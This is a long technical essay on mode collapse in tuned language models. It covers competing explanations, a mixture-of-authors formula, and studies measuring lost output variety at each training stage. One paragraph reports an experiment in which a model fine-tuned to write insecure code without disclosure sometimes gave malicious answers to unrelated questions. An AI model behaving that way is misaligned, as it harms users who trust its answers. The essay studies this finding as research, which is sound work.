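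*Simulators* had raised a similar question but left it open. janus asked whether a simulator trained only on text written by a reward-maximizing agent would become indistinguishable from such an agent, or whether differences due to the training method would remain. Top-rated samples from earlier tuned models are fairly close to text of this kind.

### The explanations of 2022

Most of the explanations came from commenters on *Mysteries of mode collapse*, many of whom still believed the model had been trained with RLHF.

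The simplest explanation for the stock reply "there is no definitive answer" predates janus's post. In the comments on Alexander's article, someone writing for the team that trained the model said that some labelers had liked such answers in certain settings, and the model had over-generalized from them. The comment added that this was probably not over-optimization of the kind seen in the summarizer. A commenter on janus's post later noticed that the template would be quite reasonable for "Are monsters real?" or "Are ghosts real?". Over-generalization explains the stock reply about as well as anything does, without a theory of simulators, but it doesn't explain the random numbers.

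Paul Christiano argued that much of the behavior was intended. A user who asks whether something is true wants the model's best answer. If the model thinks the claim is 80% likely, it should answer "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" in 80% of samples and "No" in the rest. Users of base models already lowered the temperature to get sensible behavior, but lowering it had side effects that a tuned model could avoid.

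Christiano also proposed a mechanism for the spread of collapse to unfamiliar prompts. During tuning, he suggested, the model learns to stick to the answers that it would have given at temperature 0, because these are the likeliest to be correct or reasonable. The result would look much the same if tuning had simply multiplied all the logits, the scores $z_i$ that softmax turns into probabilities, by some constant. A constant of that kind applies to a greentext as much as to a question, so there would be no puzzle about why the greentext collapsed too. He did not think this was the whole story, because the tuned model avoids some of the problems that base models have at temperature 0. Nor did he think the narrowing was always desirable, and he wanted OpenAI to offer both kinds of model. (He also pointed out that the reward can't depend on how varied the model's outputs are, which matters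 for the cause of collapse.)

Christiano also had a simple explanation for the wedding parties, which didn't rely on janus's idea of merging attractors. He attributed the difference from text-davinci-002 to the rewards. A reward for doing what the user asked favors different text after different prompts, so the attractors differ. The sentiment reward didn't depend on the prompt, and the weak sentiment predictor was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so every story had the same best ending. The over-optimized summarizer is an intermediate case, because its reward depended on the post but the wording of its summaries still fell into a single template.

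Xuan, another commenter, described a base model as a mixture of conversational agents. On this view, the model in effect samples a goal for the conversation and then chooses words that serve it. If labelers give a single rating for how good an answer is, training on those ratings will shift the mixture toward the few goals that score well. The output then contains less gibberish but reflects fewer of the goals that people have. Xuan concluded that developers should see less collapse if they collect several kinds of rating, such as whether an answer is interesting, helpful or accurate, and train the model to match the resulting distribution instead of maximizing one reward.

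FeedME turned out to use only half of that remedy. It trains by imitation but selects samples by a single overall score. If Xuan was right, imitation was not enough without the variety of ratings.

Christiano agreed that a base model behaves a bit like someone who picks a goal at random and then pursues it, but he didn't think this was a good way to respect the diversity of human goals. He would rather let the user choose the goal or have the model serve a combination of several, and a fixed reward would be enough for either.

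Gwern took the mixture idea furthest. He argued that a base model constantly infers which of the internet's many people and programs is writing, and that preference training ends this. All the ratings are combined into one dataset, as if every example began with a label naming the same agent, so the model no longer needs to infer which agent it is. He described that agent as a clerk who follows instructions slavishly and equivocates about everything, and he attributed this character more to carelessness in building the dataset than to design.

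This explanation is stronger because it covers an exception. Gwern distinguished uncertainty about which agent is writing from uncertainty about a chance event that the agent observes. Tuning removes the first kind but can leave the second intact. So a tuned model might still produce random numbers in a Python session, because Python behaves the same way for every agent and the model probably learned nothing about Python from the tuning data. He also predicted that if the tuning data included Python sessions that all used Python 3, the model would begin to forget Python 2, because its one agent never uses it.

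Another commenter thought the simulator view could be kept, and argued that tuning changes the model's prior over worlds. On this account, the tuned model behaves like a base model trained on text from a world with far more equivocation and far less hostility than ours. Anon leaves Google's lawyer meeting early because a hostile scene is unlikely to continue in such a world, and he is more likely to leave than the scene is to turn pleasant.

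This explanation works best for attractors. If someone inserts an unlikely phrase into a text, the most plausible continuation usually leads back to normality. When the commenter put "you are a murderer" into the middle of a wedding toast, the text became wholesome again. On this view, a section break before a wedding is one of many ways to return to a likely state, and explaining it doesn't require supposing that the model is seeking power. The commenter admitted that the random numbers were the hardest part to explain, and worried that the account might explain too much.

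Gwern's later example of collapse, ChatGPT's verse, suggests another mechanism, which closely resembles the GAN that hides its characters' hands. Labelers probably preferred rhyming poems, because most can tell whether a poem rhymes but find free verse much harder to judge. But a GPT model reads text in tokens that largely hide how words sound. Gwern thought that ChatGPT had memorized many pairs of rhyming words and learned to stay in simple quatrains, where it could always use one of them. It therefore looked like a skilled poet unless someone asked for another kind of poem. He suspected that it also planned its rhymes further ahead than a base model does. Someone replied, more modestly, that both models might look ahead equally well, with tuning only putting far more weight on the continuations that the look-ahead finds. Gwern doubted that anyone could use token probabilities to tell which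 explanation was right.

### The mixture as a formula

Gwern's and Xuan's explanations share a structure that a short formula captures. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the continuation and $z$ the type of author. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is how likely each type of author is given the prompt, and the second is how likely that type is to write the continuation. Xuan treats $z$ as a conversational goal, while the commenter who discussed the narrowed prior treats it as a whole world.

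Suppose that three types of author might answer "Are bugs real?", and that each can only say yes or no. A biology teacher has a weight of 0.5 and says yes with a probability of 0.9. A philosophy student has a weight of 0.3 and says yes half of the time. A conspiracy theorist has a weight of 0.2 and says yes with a probability of 0.1. The base model then says yes with a probability of

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.62$$

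which gives an entropy of 0.96 bits. If tuning makes the model certain that the teacher is writing, the probability rises to 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

Of the original 0.96 bits, about 0.33 come from not knowing who is writing. The remaining 0.63 are the average entropy once the author is known. Individual authors differ from that average, and collapse onto the philosophy student would raise the entropy to a full bit. Certainty about the author therefore makes a model repetitive only if that author is predictable, as Gwern's clerk is.

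The formula also shows how collapse could spread to text unlike the tuning data, which is the best feature of the character account. Suppose the tuning data contain ten answers to questions like this one, nine of them yes and one no, and the model treats them as one author's work. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's weight by the probability that the type would have given those ten answers. The teacher's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.985, and the conspiracy theorist's becomes negligible. If the same weights apply to a greentext, it will sound like the teacher even though the tuning data contained no greentexts.

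Chance events behave differently. If an author of any type reports the roll of a fair die, $p(y \mid x, z)$ is 1/6 for each face, so the weighted average is also 1/6, whatever the weights. The evenly distributed numbers in the Python session fit this account, but the biased die contradicts it.

The account can still hold if the tuned model settled on an author who makes up the results. (janus joked that the model was simulating either a loaded die or a dishonest reporter.) But if we can choose the author after seeing the answer, we can explain any answer. The explanation is useful only if it also predicts something else, for instance that the same author invents coin tosses and lottery results.

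### What each explanation predicts

If tuning multiplies every logit by a constant $k$, sampling at temperature $k$ undoes it exactly. In the example, raising the probability of yes from 0.62 to 0.9 requires $k$ to be about 4.5. A collapse onto the teacher also gives 0.9, and sampling at a temperature of 4.5 would return the probability to 0.62 in both cases, so a single yes-or-no question can't distinguish the two explanations.

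Asking two such questions in the same text can distinguish a model whose logits were only scaled from one that has collapsed onto the teacher. Assume that each type of author answers the second question independently of the first, with the same probabilities. In the base model, the two answers agree 72% of the time because the same author gives both. If tuning only scaled the logits, the right temperature restores this 72% as well. If the model has collapsed onto the teacher, the higher temperature restores the proportion of yes answers but not the student or the conspiracy theorist. It makes each answer less predictable separately, so the two agree only 53% of the time. More generally, a base model's samples should differ from one another but each be internally consistent, while a collapsed model at a high temperature should produce texts that contradict themselves.

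Comparing rankings is a simpler test of pure scaling, which can't reorder the options. Pure scaling fails this test for numbers, because text-davinci-002's ranking looked unrelated to its base model's. The character account allows a new ranking, since a single character's favorite number can differ from the most common choice among the many writers the base model imitates.

Under pure scaling, a prompt can restore variety only if the base model's probabilities after that prompt are already nearly even. Under the character account, a prompt can do more because it is evidence about the author. After the ten tuning answers, the teacher is about 66 times as likely as the student. A prompt that is 66 times as likely to come from the student makes the two equally likely again. That is about six bits of evidence, which a few sentences in the right style could supply. The varied examples that improved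 text-davinci-002's descriptions of letters fit this account. If tuning had reduced the other authors' weights to zero, no prompt could make those authors likely again.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asked what a labeler should write when the prompt asks for a random number between 1 and 10. If one labeler writes 7 and the model sees that example often enough, it learns to say 7. To address this, Gwern suggested identifying the author in the prompt by adding each rater's ID number to the training example. If raters 1 to 100 each roll a die before answering, the model may memorize all their answers, but it can't have memorized one for rater 101. Its best guess is then the distribution of the other hundred answers, so a user who wants a random number can ask for rater 101's answer, then rater 102's. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same data, one with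 the ID numbers and one without.

Christiano's point about best answers implies instead that a user who asks for one number will get the same one each time, because nothing is wrong with it as an answer. Asking for a list of ten different numbers should still produce a varied list, since the request then calls for variety.

**Chance events.** Scaling leaves a perfectly even distribution even, but it magnifies small biases. If a base model gives a six a 20% probability and each other face 16%, a $k$ of 4.5 raises the six to about 35%. So scaling can produce janus's loaded die if the base model already leaned slightly toward the highest number. Scaling also fits the Python result, where text-davinci-002's numbers were less even than those of its actual base, code-davinci-002. On the character account, the two models' numbers should have been equally even.

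| Explanation | Higher temperature | Different prompt | Report of a fair die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning scales up the logits | Restores the base model's output fully | Helps only where the base model is nearly even | Enlarges any bias of the base model |
| The model gives its best answer | No clear prediction | A request for variety brings variety | Any fixed result will do |
| One author or goal takes over | Flattens that author's answers and brings back no others | Evidence of another author brings that author back | Stays fair |
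| The prior over worlds narrows | Doesn't bring back the lost worlds | Text returns to what is normal in the remaining worlds | No clear prediction |

The 2022 evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The rankings count against scaling, and the loaded die counts against the character account. The narrowed prior remains possible mostly because it rules out so little. It is also possible that the model settles on an author and becomes more confident about everything that author writes. This would fit most of the observations, but an explanation with two adjustable parts can fit more results than an explanation with one, so the combination needs a harder test.

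### Later claims for the theory

By 2026, some writers were treating simulator theory as well established. *taking llms seriously as language models*, a post from January 2026, starts from the premise that post-training does damage. Someone who asks ChatGPT for news articles from 2030 can't tell whether the result is a real extrapolation from the training data, science-fiction clichés, or text tuned to sound helpful. The post proposes training a model on documents labeled with details such as "news article" and a publication date, then setting those labels to get the desired text. Gwern's rater numbers apply the same idea to labelers. The proposal would be a good use of simulator theory if it worked, but the argument for it assumes that tuning distorts the model's probabilities and provides no new evidence for this.

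In a long defense of the theory from March 2026, the author makes the stronger claim that experiments now support it thoroughly. The author treats the tuned model's output as a base model's distribution, shifted first by the assistant training and then by the conversation, but warns that this is less secure for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. The author also acknowledges that the early version of the theory did not consider tuned models, and adds a correction to account for mode collapse. RLHF penalizes errors, and many errors are rare, so training pushes the model toward typical behavior at every level, from spelling to character. This explanation may well be true, but it does not follow from simulator theory.

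The evidence in this defense comes mostly from other experiments. Owain Evans, Jan Betley and their colleagues fine-tuned an assistant to write insecure code without saying so, and found that it sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They also fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in that century. Both results fit the step from tuning data to author in the formula above. The model treats a narrow set of examples as evidence about who is writing, and applies the conclusion to other topics.

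Neither experiment was about loss of variety, and the insecure code complicates the link because the examples don't reveal why anyone would write such code. According to the defense, the tuned model should therefore spread its probability over many possible writers, including a spy, an internet troll and the assistant to a professor of computer security. If this is right, tuning on narrow data can spread a model's probability more widely over possible writers than before. Collapse onto one author would then depend on both the amount of tuning and how clearly the data point to a single author.

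Members of Evans's team had read *Simulators*, but they didn't derive the experiments from it, and the insecure code results surprised them. The defense cites its author's January 2024 warning that training that rewards one kind of human misbehavior could bring out misbehavior much more widely. This predicted something close to the result, but the author concedes that nobody guided by simulator theory ran the experiment first.

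Anthropic also adopted a version of the character account in 2026, calling it the "persona selection model". It describes a language model as an actor or author with a vast repertoire of characters, one of which is the assistant that users talk to. In a discussion of the idea, a co-author of Anthropic's post rejected the suggestion that a null result in the bird-name experiment could also have been presented as support. Outdated bird names are much better evidence of a nineteenth-century writer than of a modern one, so it would have counted against the account if the model's behavior had not changed. The co-author added that the insecure-code result had changed the minds of several people who had doubted the persona view.

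The reply works for the bird names, but mode collapse doesn't test simulator theory in the same way, because a reader of *Simulators* could have explained either result. If text-davinci-002 had stayed as varied as its base model, the reader could have said that it was still a simulator. When it became less varied, the same reader could say that tuning had turned it into something else.

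## How much output variety is lost, and at which training stage

The 2022 explanations did not include a good estimate of how much variety tuning removes. janus had screenshots of striking cases, and the replication used four prompts for random numbers. Later researchers could make better estimates because some developers release a base model along with the version produced by each later training stage. In the best-documented cases, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than the preference training that followed. The loss is not necessarily bad, since wrong answers also add variety.

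### Ways to measure variety

Most studies have a model answer the same prompt several times and reduce the answers to one number. A simple method counts distinct n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. If ten answers contain 1,000 three-token runs and 400 of them are different, the score is 0.4. Longer texts tend to score lower, because common phrases recur. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, correct for this with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD):

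$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right)}$$

Here $U$ is the number of different n-grams, $T$ is the total number of n-grams, and $V$ is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the average number of different items in $T$ random draws from $V$ options.

Counting n-grams measures wording, and two answers can recommend the same car without sharing a phrase. Semantic diversity, the variety in meaning, calls for embeddings, which Gwern had suggested in 2023. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the mean distance over all pairs is

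$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. It arranges them in a $K \times K$ matrix, divides the matrix by $K$, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1 as probabilities do. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

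Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated answers score 16. Two equal-sized groups of identical answers score 2 if the groups are unrelated to each other.

The two measures can disagree. Fifteen identical answers and one unrelated answer have a mean distance of 0.125 and a Vendi score of about 1.3. If every pair of the sixteen answers differs by 0.125, the mean distance is the same but the Vendi score is almost 2. Neither measure counts ideas, which requires sorting the answers into groups of equivalent ones. Researchers usually have another model do the sorting.

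Variety among a model's answers to the same prompt also differs from variety across prompts. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt can still answer different prompts very differently. text-davinci-002 was closer to this case because it had separate attractors for different kinds of prompt. The model that ended every story at a wedding party had lost variety across prompts as well. Most of the later studies measure only variety among answers to the same prompt.

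### Tuned models and their base models

In an early controlled comparison in 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries from 7-billion-parameter models less varied than SFT did, in both wording and meaning. Variety fell both among outputs for the same prompt and across prompts. On a second task, following general instructions, they found no meaningful difference, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Comparing RLHF with SFT can't show how much variety SFT had already removed, because that requires a comparison with the base model. Also in 2023, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting reported that the first release of ChatGPT could not produce varied jokes.

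*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base models of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions of each. One was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open recipe that applies SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, with one version from each stage.

West and Potts's first test was similar to janus's. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The tuned models favored 7, and by a standard measure their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time, while the SFT version was the least skewed of the tuned models. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so the tuning seems to have exaggerated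 an existing preference. In janus's case, by contrast, the favorite changed from 42 to 97.

When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, all the models used the numbers more evenly. The base models' lists most often contained three repeats, as a fair process's lists do. The tuned models had learned what random numbers look like to people, so their lists most often had no repeats. A fair process produces such a list only about once in 650 tries.

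The researchers also had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. In their version of hide and seek, the model picks one of several hiding places, and a program that can read the model's probabilities searches the most likely one. The score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly unpredictable player scores about 71.

| Model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
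|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −13.0 | −38.0 |

SFT lowered the smaller model's score by 52 points and the larger one's by 45. DPO then lowered them by another 32 and 36, and reinforcement learning by only 5 and 3. The base models also did best at rock-paper-scissors, but the SFT versions were within 7 points of them, and most of the drop came in later stages. Both games measure how well an opponent can guess the next move, which is related to the variety of longer texts but not the same as it.

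For longer texts, West and Potts ran small poetry contests with the 70-billion-parameter models. On each of four topics, people compared pairs of poems from a set of 15, with five each by the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, the best-liked poem in one and the most pleasant poem in none. Its coffee poem was about adenosine and receptors, while the tuned models wrote about aroma and morning. Across poems, people's preference had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest one with pleasantness (0.34). Four contests are too few to establish much, but the results fit the idea that training on preferences rewards pleasant poems more than unusual ones.

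### How alike the answers of popular assistants are

Companies rarely release the base models behind their popular assistants, so most studies of those assistants compare them with people or with one another. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 tuned models on 1,100 prompts that invite many answers, such as requests for a riddle or the best car of 2023. They drew ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1 and counted how many differed in substance. Two answers counted as the same if someone who had seen one would gain nothing from the other. A small classifier made these judgments after training on 1,000 pairs hand-labeled by the researchers. Its judgments matched theirs on 79% of new pairs (an appendix gives 71%), so individual counts are rough.

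GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers out of ten on average, Gemini 1.5 Pro 1.9, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. Small models gave more, with 5.7 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 6.7 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones in the same family, but Llama's 405-billion-parameter model gave more distinct answers than its 70-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o gave more than GPT-4o mini. Some of the small models' variety was also of little use, as the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored below GPT-4o on a combined measure of novelty and quality.

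Eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked to recommend a car, they named eight different ones, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers that Zhang and colleagues print. Averaged over these prompts, the eight people gave more varied answers than each of the three assistants compared with them, even though they all worked or studied at the same institution. When an assistant was shown its earlier answers and told to give a different one, its variety roughly matched theirs. So the other answers were still available, as janus had found by looking below the top-ranked token.

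Comparing one model with eight people is less fair than it looks. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person asked again for the best car will probably name the same one. Whether an assistant should behave like one person or like a population depends partly on what users want. The study also included no base models, so it shows how uniform the assistants are but not how much of that uniformity is due to tuning.

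Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They sampled at temperature 1, excluding the least likely tokens that made up the last 10% of the probability at each step. For 79% of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies sometimes used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

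If this is right, asking a second company's assistant adds less variety than a user might expect. Jiang and colleagues have not established the cause, but they suggest shared data and training on other models' output as possible explanations. All these models were also pretrained on largely the same internet text, so their similarity alone isn't evidence that preference training is responsible.

A similarity of 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Random pairs of answers to different questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used answers from 43 of the models to measure the similarity of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing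 it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same question exceeded 0.8, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

The critique also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*. On a two-dimensional plot, 25 models' metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compares time to. Among 2,150 answers from the original project, 90% used a river and only 3% anything to do with weaving, and the rest was a long tail of rare comparisons. The description with two clusters was wrong, but this particular prompt looks even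 more collapsed without it. (It was also a favorable choice. Of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time produced nearly the least varied metaphors.)

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a varied group of human writers might also make the comparison often. Neither team has the human answers needed to settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online for three prompts, but excluded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

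Their 15 models included newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and older ones, such as GPT-4o. Across the twelve metaphor topics, answers by the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the earlier results. The prompts differed from the earlier ones and the average mixes old and new models, but the result gives no sign that the problem had gone away by early 2026.

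In another experiment, they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One geometric measure of variety, computed from the embeddings of all the models' answers together, more than tripled. The effective number of ideas, calculated from a language model's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Embeddings reflect style as well as ideas, so a large increase in measured variety may be mostly a change in style.

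### Three training lines of Olmo 3

Attributing a loss to a training stage requires a developer who has published every intermediate version. The Allen Institute for AI did this for Olmo 3, a family of open models, and Karouzos and colleagues used 13 versions with 7 billion parameters. All of them descend from one base model, along three lines:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data are about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
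- **Instruct** models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO. Reinforcement learning starts from the base model, with different rewards for different versions.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, arithmetic, programming, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only final answers. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

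| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The mean distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the final Think model's 16 answers were only as varied as 1.3 distinct answers.

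Olmo's developers started the Instruct line from the Think line after SFT, not from the base model. At that point the model had only 38% of its variety left, and fine-tuning on the Instruct data raised this to 62%. The 38% loss in the table's Instruct row is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT. A collapsed model can evidently recover some variety if later examples are varied enough.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines mainly to data. Two teacher models produce similar answers, and a model that imitates them well will be just as uniform. But the lines differ in starting point and answer format as well as number of teachers. A cleaner test would run the same SFT stage with two teachers and then with ten, changing nothing else.

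The same reasoning applies to DPO, which reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line. The Think line had little variety left to lose by that stage, so the smaller drop doesn't show that DPO itself preserves variety better in reasoning models. Someone who measured only the Think line could wrongly conclude that DPO barely reduces variety.

The RL-Zero models are weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of them hadn't changed much. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge model rated their stories about as good as the base model's. The clearest exception, a version trained longer on programming, went from under 2% to 66% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Its answers there were slightly more varied overall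 than the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied than the base model's correct programs.

These results also provide little evidence about the kind of RLHF discussed in 2022. Olmo's reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a sum is right, whereas InstructGPT learned from a model of human preferences. Rewarding correct arithmetic does not reward a model for changing how it tells stories.

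### Wording and meaning

Wording often became more varied even as meanings became more uniform. On story prompts, the Think line's EAD score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In both the Think and the Instruct line, the final model's wording was more varied than the base model's on ten of the 15 tasks and less varied on the other five, which were mostly arithmetic and programming. Gwern had this case, many phrasings of one story, in mind when he objected to measuring token entropy.

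Part of the rise may be an artifact, because base models sometimes get stuck in loops, and looping text contains few distinct n-grams. A model that loops less would score higher on variety of wording even if it had no more ways to phrase an answer.

Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. By this measure, the Think models' stories and their answers about contested values still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. The models may still express different views in similar language, or they may be inconsistent, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

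They also checked whether written reasoning causes the uniformity, by making the Think models answer without it. Variety hardly changed on most tasks, and they conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights. Their results for summaries of Reddit posts don't fit this conclusion. Without reasoning, the variety of the final model's summaries doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to human-written ones fell from 38% to 12.5%, so much of the recovered variety may come from bad summaries.

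All these numbers come from one family of small models, and another developer's models could lose variety at other stages. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. A lower temperature narrows every model's output, but not necessarily by the same proportion, so the percentages could differ at temperature 1.

### Lost variety and lost error

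Losing variety is an improvement when the lost outputs are wrong, such as a base model's incorrect answers to an arithmetic problem. Mode collapse is a problem only if the model also loses outputs worth keeping.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If tuning had only removed errors, the correct answers should be as varied as before. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. Its last column divides the loss of variety among correct answers by the loss of variety among all answers.

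| Task | Loss, all answers | Loss, correct answers only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.089 | 0.062 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.097 | 0.058 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% |

(The text of the paper gives lower shares for some tasks, including 38% for MBPP, but the scores it reports for the final models imply the ratios above.)

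On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among incorrect answers, while on the other five tasks correct answers became considerably more alike. The HumanEval figure is the least reliable, because the base model found at least one correct program in 16 tries for only 14% of the problems. Its variety among correct answers could be measured only on the few problems it solved at least twice, which were probably the easiest.

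Variety among correct answers can be useful. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one can improve accuracy, and this works better if the samples don't all make the same mistake. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% and the final Think model's only from 93% to 93.4%. Much of that difference arises because the Think model had little room to improve. Algebra gives a fairer comparison, because the Think model without its reasoning and one RL-Zero model both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

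Users may care more about how many different good answers they get than about how alike those answers are. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) call their measure of this "effective semantic diversity" in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. In its simplest form, it is the number of different acceptable outputs divided by the number of samples.

The researchers rewrote 108 programming-contest problems to specify the input but not the task, so a model could write a program that computed anything. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. The measure was precise for programs because two counted as the same if they returned the same results on every test input, however different their code looked. The researchers also used 100 story prompts, for which another language model judged both quality and similarity.

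One study compared Llama base models with versions tuned by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Preference training often reduced variety on measures that ignore quality. The preference-tuned models scored higher than both the base and SFT models on effective semantic diversity, which accounts for quality, but their output was less varied when only acceptable programs were compared.

An invented example shows how all of this can be true at once. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and 18 of those do different things. A tuned model also writes 100, of which 80 run and 50 of those do different things. The base model's working programs are more varied, since 90% of them do different things, compared with about 63% of the tuned model's. But someone who wants many different working programs gets 50 from the tuned model and only 18 from the base model.

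The objection is partly right, because tuning can increase the variety of usable answers, especially where the base model mostly fails. But both studies found less variety among the good answers, which the removal of errors can't explain. This narrowing matters most where nearly every answer is acceptable before tuning, as with metaphors about time, because there are few failures for tuning to remove.

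### Models that are too varied

These comparisons treat the base model as the standard, but it isn't always the right one. If 90% of people give the same answer to a survey question, a model meant to represent them should give that answer 90% of the time. A model that gives it only 60% of the time is too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with the distribution it is supposed to match, using the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution $p$ it is $C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$, and $1/C(p)$ is the effective number of options. A uniform choice among the integers from 0 to 100 has 101 effective options. If a model gives one integer a probability of 70% and spreads the rest evenly, as text-davinci-002 roughly did on its most skewed prompts, the effective number falls to about two. If $p$ is the target distribution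 and $q$ is the model's, the ratio $R = C(q)/C(p)$ is above 1 for a collapsed model and below 1 for one that is too varied. For longer answers, the researchers replace exact matches with a measure of similarity.

They tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they offered roughly a third to two thirds as many effective options as real respondents. On programming problems, the ratios against human-written programs ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs were more varied than the human ones. When all four models were then fine-tuned on the human data, the ratios moved toward 1 from above and below as the number of examples grew.

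SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output, and the researchers' mathematics shows why. Let $b$ be the model's average error, meaning its average prediction over many training runs minus the target $p$. Then the expected ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\text{variance} + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p \cdot b\right]$$

The variance between training runs and the squared error can only raise the ratio. The last term can have either sign, and it is negative when the model gives too little probability to common answers. In the survey example, the target is 90% and 10% and the model gives 60% and 40%, so the squared error is 0.18 and the last term is −0.48. If every training run produces the same model, the variance is zero and the ratio is about 0.63.

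They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, the excess log loss measured with natural logarithms. A model that predicts the target perfectly must therefore have the same amount of variety as the target. But the bound is loose for varied targets. If the target has 100 effective options and the excess loss is 0.01, the model could still have as few as nine.

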